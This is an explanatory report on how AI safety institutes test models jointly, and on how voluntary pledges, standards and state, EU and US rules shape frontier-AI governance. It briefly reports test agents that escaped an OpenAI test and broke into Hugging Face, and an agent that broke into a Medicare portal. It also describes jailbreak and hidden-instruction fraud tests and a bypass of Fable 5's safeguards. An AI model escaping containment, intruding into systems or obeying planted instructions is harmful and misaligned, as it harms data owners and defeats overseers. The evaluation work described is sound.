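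An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops testing methods. Institutes and similar offices formed a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) sets out plans for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. It qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share its results.

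Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The same article finds that CAISI's main work, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, has hardly changed.

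In December 2025 the network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) quotes the official reason, a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. The network's modest technical purpose may be part of the reason the United States remains a member under a president who rejects any global control of AI.

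The members' resources are very unequal. Britain began in 2023 with £100 million, Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, and Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million for 2024. These sums cover different periods and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

Access to models matters at least as much as money, and the United States is far ahead on access. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. Microsoft signed a similar agreement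 with the British institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

### One model, three scores

The network's pilot exercise shows why institutes need to compare their testing methods before they compare models. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The table gives their results on school mathematics problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, as reported in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

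| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after correction | Reading (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together, and found that the gap in mathematics came from unintended technical differences. They had used different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different software for extracting its final answer. If a rule had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 92%, Singapore would at first have exempted a model that the other two regulated.

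The reading gap arose because the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the others gave it basic ones. None of the skills tested is dangerous, but the same difference in effort would matter in a test of hacking or biology, where a team that tries less hard makes a model look safer than it is. Institutes therefore have to agree on both the test questions and how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities.

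### Ten languages

In its next exercise, published in February 2025, the network tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on the translations and the English originals. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

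Human reviewers judged 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's to be safe and relevant. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but within about 10–15%. The models were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to jailbreaking prompts were acceptable. On privacy, results were worse in English than in other languages.

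The institutes also tried a third AI model as an automatic judge. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The disagreements arose most often when an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge rated it safe because of the warning. An institute that relied on such a judge would overstate a model's safety by a different amount in each language.

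Some differences came from national laws rather than from the models. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. A better method cannot remove this kind of disagreement.

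### Agents and fraud

In July 2025 the network published results for AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no real money could move.

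The larger of the two agents passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the earlier exercise, which tested chat models, the best results for a single category were about 99%. The drop suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but part of it arose because an agent also failed tasks with vague instructions if it could not operate the tool. The pass rate therefore counted some technical errors as unsafe behavior. Execution failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

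Translation added errors too. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the software tool that looked it up, the tool broke. With 156 tasks and one run per language, chance could move a pass rate of 46% by about eight points either way, so small differences between languages mean little. The automatic judges were less reliable than before. The better one disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, and the other on 23–41%.

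Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a separate set of hacking tests on two open models, changing one setting at a time to see which affected the results. The choice of test mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly helped.

The number of attempts also mattered. On the easier of the two hacking tests, each model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others for about half the tasks (57% for one model and 49% for the other). If a model has a 20% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, a tester who runs it once will probably see it fail, while one who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A real attacker can keep trying, so a single attempt can understate the risk. Governments that allow different numbers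 of attempts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Who runs the tests

Taking part in these exercises has not given every government the means to repeat them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent tests and reviewed the Kiswahili answers, but has no documented run of a model in any exercise. A government in that position makes its own decisions using evidence that others have produced.

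Poverty does not fully explain the pattern, because Canada has no documented run either. Adan and colleagues accept that published records cannot show whether the two countries chose this role. Having one institute run everything prevents accidents like the one in mathematics, but it also removes the independent check that exposed that accident. Australia and Japan kept some of that check in the language exercise by repeating the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

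The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, although the testers used software that CAISI had written. A November 2026 study by Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise. The network has instead moved towards written guidance. It completed its first good-practice document around its 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's abilities, making scores comparable and keeping logs.

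The institutes' joint testing exercises do not show that governments would act alike on a worrying result. The institutes designed them to improve methods, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against taking the scores as a sign that a system is fit for release. In an essay for the network, the French institute advises evaluators to establish first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Governments have not yet done this together.

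### Standards, certificates and purchasing

Standards bodies are another route to common practice, and they include countries outside the network. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national bodies, with one vote per country. They set up a joint committee on AI in 2017. An American body provides its secretariat, China is an active member, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing.

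In December 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company that follows it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records. An outside certifier can then inspect the company and certify it.

Certifiable standards spread when buyers ask for them. A government department or large bank requires the certificate in its contracts, suppliers obtain it to keep the business, and some of them demand it from their own subcontractors. A supplier that earns 10% on sales recovers a $200,000 certification cost once the certificate secures $2 million of orders. ISO 9001, a quality management standard, became common partly in this way, and more than a million certificates are now in force. Laws can also refer to standards, but buyers can require them without any new law.

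Government purchasing could also lead companies to adopt the testing institutes' methods. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI is working on ways to evaluate AI systems with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the American government. Suppliers seeking federal contracts would then have a reason to use those methods, even if no law required them.

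A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's procedures and does not show that a particular model is safe. A developer could be certified and still release a model that helps people write malicious software, provided it had followed its own process. The standard is therefore better suited to ordinary business uses of AI than to the extreme risks of frontier models.

### Interoperability and its obstacles

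Companies face many overlapping rules and standards, and the usual remedy is interoperability. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025; current version January 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Technical interoperability means that different systems can connect and exchange data. Regulatory interoperability means that rules in different places overlap on purpose, for instance because several countries build the same standard into their regulations. It does not require identical laws, since two regulators can accept the same test report and still set different limits.

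Faveri and colleagues identify four obstacles:

- rules differ in their content and from one jurisdiction to another
- the technology changes faster than the rules
- many regulatory measures have a narrow focus
- AI systems are technically hard to connect

One database lists more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects. A company may not know which of them to follow, or which firm to hire to check its compliance. Writing another standard to unify the rest can make this worse. One lesson drawn from nanotechnology, telecommunications and the internet is to agree early on definitions and measurements, which the testing institutes are attempting to do.

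Critics of standards bodies object that the regulated industry writes much of the text of the standards. Most committee experts need an employer willing to pay for years of meetings, and large technology companies can afford this more easily than charities or small countries. Research on the subject also has ties to industry. Google's philanthropic arm paid for Faveri and colleagues' study, and two Microsoft employees sat on its advisory group, although the researchers say they have no conflicts of interest.

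Defenders can answer that a standard written without industry engineers might be impossible to apply, and that countries, not companies, cast the final votes. But a national delegation may be mostly company employees. Governments could reduce companies' influence by paying independent experts to attend, and by having their testing institutes write the parts that determine whether a model passes.

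### Where access and membership run out

Joint testing is easiest with models that anyone can download. All the models in the pilot, the language exercise and the joint hacking tests were open, so the institutes didn't need permission to test them. The most capable models are mostly closed, and their developers can refuse to let a government examine them or can end a voluntary agreement.

The American agreements show that companies will sometimes give extensive access without being legally required to. But these agreements also depend heavily on the current government. CAISI has no permanent legal basis, and Tom's Hardware reports that a new director was pushed out after four days in 2026, with White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. Foreign institutes therefore cannot assume that the office they work with will keep its staff or purpose.

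In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Secrecy may keep attackers from learning about the tests, but it also prevents other governments from copying them or aligning their own tests with them.

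India and China are outside the network. The automatic judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute was there to examine the two Indian languages. China's absence matters more for dangerous capabilities, because its developers make some of the strongest models. Members can test the open models, but not those that a Chinese company keeps private.

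### What the United States and China could exchange

The two governments have discussed sharing some of this knowledge directly. In early November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. A Reuters report on his account of the Shenzhen summit later that month covers human involvement in military decisions but does not mention an exchange on testing.

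Sharing test methods can spread dangerous knowledge. Detailed questions and answers about biological weapons would help someone make one, and a working jailbreak would help people misuse a model. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. In an essay described by UK AISI, the Canadian institute therefore recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold hazardous data. The network has not settled exactly what to share, which remains an open question in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

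The ratings below are judgements about what rivals could exchange.

| Material | Use to the other country | Danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts, time limits and scoring rules | High | Low |
| Ways to keep an agent inside its test environment | High | Low |
| Scores on an open model that both can download | Medium | Low |
| Scores on an unreleased model | High | Medium, because they reveal how advanced it is |
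| Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities | High | Medium, because they also help to build stronger systems |
| Biological test questions with answers, or working jailbreaks | High | High |

Containment is a good place to start because developers in both countries need it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an OpenAI test. In October 2026 researchers reported that agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent were seeking information from a map application. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

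Two obstacles remain even for harmless material. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in the same article, that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal problems that could hurt their reputation. China also has reason to be wary of CAISI, because NIST lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its testing agreements. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that American questions about testing were also meant to find out how far behind China is.

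The two countries could avoid much of this difficulty by comparing methods on an open model. Each would download the same model, test it with its own secret biology or hacking questions, and send the other only the scores and settings. If the scores differed widely, they could look for the cause using harmless questions, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with mathematics questions. Neither government would learn anything about the other's unreleased models, but each would know how to interpret the other's results if they later agreed to exchange them.

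## How non-binding texts become law, or delay it

Companies don't have to act on the results when governments compare test scores. A testing method, pledge or declaration gains legal force only when somebody with authority adopts it. Lawyers call this hardening, and it can happen in five ways.

| Who adopts the text | How it gains force | Closest example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A statute turns the pledge into a duty | California's SB 53 |
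| Regulator | Following a code counts as evidence of compliance | The EU's Code of Practice |
| Buyer | A contract makes the text a condition of sale | Purchasers that require ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Court | A judge uses the text to decide what a careful company would have done | No ruling yet |
| Treaty negotiators | A treaty copies the text or refers to it | The definition of an AI system in the Council of Europe convention |

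The convention is a small example. Its drafters took their definition from the OECD's voluntary Recommendation, and the convention is still not in force.

Contracts can make a non-binding text binding without legislation. Bankers at the International Chamber of Commerce wrote down their own rules for letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay an exporter on receipt of the right documents. Banks wrote the rules into each letter, and a UN convention and American commercial law later took them up. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) collects this and many other cases.

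A powerful buyer can also use a contract to remove a voluntary limit. Anthropic refuses to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", which would include fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. In 2026 the government proposed contract terms that would give it unrestricted use of the AI tools it buys, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. The government also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two are in court over the label.

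In court, a pledge could help show what counts as reasonable care. In the classic American case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may take less care than it should. On that reasoning, a developer that ignored precautions most of its rivals had published would look careless, and one that followed them could still be held liable. No court has yet decided a case about a frontier model on this reasoning. California's suit against OpenAI instead uses the company's safety promises as evidence that it deceived the public.

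If courts hold companies to their voluntary commitments, a company that promises more gives future plaintiffs more to quote, so its lawyers have a reason to keep its next safety framework vague.

### From company frameworks to state laws

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The Seoul commitments then spread the practice. California's legislature first tried to go well beyond these commitments with SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against critical harms and let the state sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

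SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, builds on what the companies were already doing. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model nears them, and how it protects the model's weights. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

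The most important clause lets the attorney general fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. Before January 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked only bad publicity. Now that is illegal, although the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. On the three scales, the statute raised obligation and left most of the precision to the companies.

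California's duty to report critical incidents is narrow. It mainly covers events that kill or injure people or raise the risk of catastrophe. It would probably not cover an agent breaking into a Medicare portal and copying data, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis by Gomez and colleagues that finds other gaps. Developers need not report near misses, and nobody adds up related incidents that are each too small to count.

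Two other states have built on the Californian model. The first date in the table is when the governor signed.

| Law | Signed | In force | Notable addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Duty to publish a framework and follow it |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

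New York's legislature had passed a harsher bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to cut the maximum to $1 million and bring the text closer to California's. The state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The White House Accord promises an outside auditor sooner than the Illinois law requires one, but no court can enforce that promise.

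These laws show pledges and statutes complementing each other, though partly because legislators chose an easy target. Most of the large American developers already had frameworks, so a duty to publish one changed little for them. The laws constrain companies that would otherwise have published nothing or quietly ignored what they published. This is another case of the selection effect, in which governments most readily turn promises into law when powerful parties already keep them.

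A federal bill could take the process further or partly reverse it. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require developers of frontier models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The three state laws give no state that power. But according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office says the bill would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte and Trahan's wider draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models. If Congress adopted the bar and then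 weakened the duties, companies would be less regulated than they are now.

### A voluntary code with duties behind it

The European Union reached a similar result by passing the statute first. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models in the Union to document them and respect copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, gives the details.

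Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. A signatory that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means and, according to the Commission's guidelines, should expect more requests for information. The Code's safety chapter is also more precise than any of the summit pledges. For example, a signatory has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in, though the Code might not have covered that breach because it happened in Australia and involved an internal model.

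More than 20 companies signed the Code at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and later signed the White House Accord, neither of which a regulator can enforce. Its refusal to sign the Code suggests that companies expect a voluntary signature to constrain them when it is backed by law.

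For the first year the Commission's AI Office could only encourage companies to comply. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. It has said that for signatories it will mainly check whether they keep to the Code, and that it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

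The size of the penalty matters because, as explained earlier, a company keeps its pledge if a delay costs less than the chance of being caught times the loss. If a company had $50 billion in annual revenue and a safety delay would cost it $200 million, California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would not make the delay worthwhile by itself, even if the state were certain to find out. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, which would make the delay worthwhile if the chance of paying it were above about 13%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the chance of a fine would need to be higher than that.

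Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of a disagreement over whether the Code affects conduct outside Europe. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only to European customers, because the documents cost little compared with building the model. Privacy law was different, since firms had to rebuild their data systems to comply and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. Iradukunda replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a company that had to train or protect a model differently for Europe would find it cheaper to do so for everybody. Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for testing and weight security, which a company does once per model, and Christoph's seems stronger for reports to officials.

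### Rules in twenty places that build no frontier models

California and the EU are unusual. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. They recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing severe risks, testing, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. The figures are as of 30 July 2026.

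Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies, codes and proposals. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, and the definitions that exist are mostly in documents that nobody can enforce. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

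The 22% figure counts provisions, not their effect, so a government that publishes a long guidance document lowers its share of binding provisions without weakening any law. The finding about evaluation duties is harder to dismiss. It means that most of these governments have created offices to monitor models without giving them the power to act on what they find. Their binding rules also apply late, since prohibitions cover uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities.

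A single survey cannot show whether the guidance will become law. It may in some places, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 countries. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of the gaps at home without first agreeing internationally on which abilities to prohibit. This is reasonable for incident reports and testing offices but less convincing for duties on developers, because a country with no developers of its own must enforce them against foreign companies that could withdraw from its market.

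### A voluntary framework and an export ban

A non-binding text can also change how companies behave without becoming law, if they fear what the government will do to those that ignore it. This happened in the United States in June 2026.

The White House had considered mandatory testing, and an earlier draft of President Trump's order proposed a 90-day review before release, according to The Next Web, but officials scrapped it in May. Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It asks companies to submit their most capable models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and one clause rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order nonetheless has the National Security Agency administer classified benchmarks, tests that measure what a model can do.

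| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary review |
| 10 June | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for mandatory outside testing |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | The department lets listed partners use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
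| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. The department responded with an export ban and reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It argued that other models on the market could already do the same things.

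Anthropic got Fable 5 back after 19 days, on terms that nobody had published in advance. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that, according to the commerce secretary, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

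The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps add up to a licence, because the government decides what standard a model has to meet, who may see it early and when the public may have it, and companies know what happened to Anthropic. The center is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. It adds that nobody knows what a company must do to get the licence, and that apparently even the officials who grant it don't know.

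OpenAI's choice shows how the threat of a shutdown could work. It waited about 12 days for clearance, while Anthropic lost 19 days to a shutdown. If a company loses the same amount each day without a full launch, refusing to wait is worse than waiting only if the chance of a shutdown is above 12/19, or 63%. But a shutdown also drives away customers who had come to depend on the model. If that loss equals another 30 days without a full launch, the threshold falls to 12/49, or 24%. These losses are guesses, but they show why a company might accept a request that it could legally refuse.

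Before the export ban, however, Just Security pointed out that the order creates no licensing system and could not lawfully create one without a statute. It expected the courts to stop any attempt at once. Officials also described the ban as a response to one company's behaviour. One told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate had failed. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness".

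Just Security was right about the order, but the government instead used existing export law, which gives the Commerce Department wide discretion. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), it is unsettled whether that law covers a model that foreigners use over the internet but whose weights never leave the country. The question remains open because Anthropic resolved the matter by private agreement.

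"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what happened to two companies in June and July, but it is less certain that it describes a lasting system. The evidence is only one punishment and one granted request, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. The claim is also hard to prove or refute because the administration has still not published its framework.

This arrangement is also a poor substitute for either soft or hard law. A normal pledge leaves companies free and tells the public what they promised. A statute takes that freedom away but gives companies known rules and a court to appeal to. Here companies had little freedom and no published rules. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* still sees some value in the order, because a proper mandatory system would need a benchmark for identifying when a model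 has become dangerous. If Congress ever passes such a system, it could write the benchmark into law.

### When soft and hard law are rivals

In most of these cases, either a voluntary text came first and law followed, or law came first and a voluntary text filled in the detail. Most scholars likewise describe soft and hard law as alternatives or partners. Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments also write one kind of text to weaken the other, and they propose conditions for each outcome.

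| Situation | Likely result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful states agree on policy | Soft and hard law build on each other | Rules against bribing foreign officials |
| Powerful states disagree | Each promotes rival rules in the forum that suits it | Genetically modified food, trade in films |
| Powerful states agree, but weaker ones object | Weaker states seek opposing rules in other forums | Patents on medicines |
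| People at home resist carrying out an agreed rule | New texts that reinforce the rule or oppose it | Bankruptcy reform in Indonesia |

A fifth hypothesis is that a government prefers hard law if it is sure what it wants and can find enough allies, and otherwise falls back on soft law.

A dispute over trade in films shows how non-binding declarations can lead to a treaty. The United States wanted the WTO to open national markets to its films and television, and the EU wanted to protect European culture. When the EU could not get an exception in trade law, it supported a Council of Europe declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, a worldwide declaration at UNESCO in 2001, and then a UNESCO convention in 2005, which only the United States and Israel voted against. The convention imposes only weak duties, and no court can make binding rulings under it. Shaffer and Pollack think its main purpose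 was to give WTO judges a reason to apply trade rules less strictly.

Rivalry between governments can change the texts themselves. The Codex Alimentarius, an international body, sets voluntary food standards. Its meetings used to be quiet gatherings of food scientists, because countries could ignore any standard they disliked. Under a new WTO agreement in 1995, countries that follow Codex standards are presumed to comply with trade law. That year the United States forced a vote on growth hormones in beef and won by 33 to 29, with seven abstentions. It soon brought a WTO complaint against the EU's ban on such beef. Governments then began sending diplomats and trade officials to Codex. On one committee their number rose from 10 in 1992 to 41 in 2001, and the talks became harder.

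The hard law also became softer. In 2006, a WTO panel ruled on the EU's delays in approving genetically modified crops. Its ruling ran to more than a thousand pages but avoided deciding whether the crops were safe. Shaffer and Pollack suspect that a rival biosafety treaty with over 150 parties made the panel cautious, though they accept that nobody can know its motives.

They present their cases as a first exploration of the hypotheses, and most are trade disputes between the United States and the EU. The cases illustrate rivalry well but are weak evidence of how common it is. They similarly criticize other scholars for drawing too many examples from subjects on which the two powers agreed.

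AI fits the second situation better than the first, because the United States, the EU and China disagree about who should govern it. What happened with Codex could also happen with technical standards for AI. Another WTO agreement requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A government that objected to the EU's AI rules could argue that they require more than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Companies would then have a reason to fight over the wording of a standard that binds nobody today, and trade lawyers might join the engineers on the committee that writes it.

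### Whether pledges delay regulation

Critics of company pledges make a domestic version of the rivalry argument. They say that a pledge lets companies look responsible, reduces public pressure for a law, and gives politicians who oppose regulation an alternative to point to. Shaffer and Pollack write mainly about states, but they observe that private groups rely on soft law because it is the only kind they can make by themselves.

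The critics' best evidence comes from 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that after the meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", did not commit to any legislation, and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles". The Accord's signatories concede only that a law may make sense "over time". The White House commitments of 2023 were firmer, since the companies intended them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has passed no such law on frontier models.

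On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give it new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident threatened national security. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked the request by objecting. Unanimous consent skips a vote, but any one senator can stop it.

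The timing does not show that the Accord blocked the bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks between the parties had already stalled by early that morning. Johnson had said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and Trump had dismissed the industry's calls for regulation the next day. Republican members quoted in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* (2026) were already wary of regulation nearly two weeks before the Accord. According to Roll Call, Cruz gave other reasons for objecting. He thought the bill gave the board too much power, preferred a role for independent judges, and wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state rules.

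Cruz was also working on his own bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which Warner thought was well meant but too focused on reporting incidents after they happen. So the senators who wanted a law disagreed over who should enforce it, when officials should step in, and whether the states should keep their own rules. Shaffer and Pollack expect this kind of conflict over who gains power to turn soft and hard law into rivals. These conflicts existed before the Accord and would have blocked Warner's bill even without it.

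The Accord may still delay a law in subtler ways. Johnson used it to answer a question about legislation on the day it appeared, and a member of Congress who prefers to wait can now cite the auditors the companies have promised to hire by the end of December. It is hard to measure this effect without knowing what Congress would have done without the Accord. The states are a rough comparison, because their legislators faced the same pledges. California, where most of the signatories have their headquarters, passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed. The pledges did not prevent those laws, and SB 53 would have been harder to draft without the frameworks that the pledges produced.

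Companies have sometimes openly tried to substitute voluntary agreements for binding law. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Granting the request would have let companies exempt themselves from California law by signing a voluntary agreement, which is much closer to what the critics describe than anything that happened in the Senate on 29 September.

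Other signatories want more law. Amodei, who signed the Accord, proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit.

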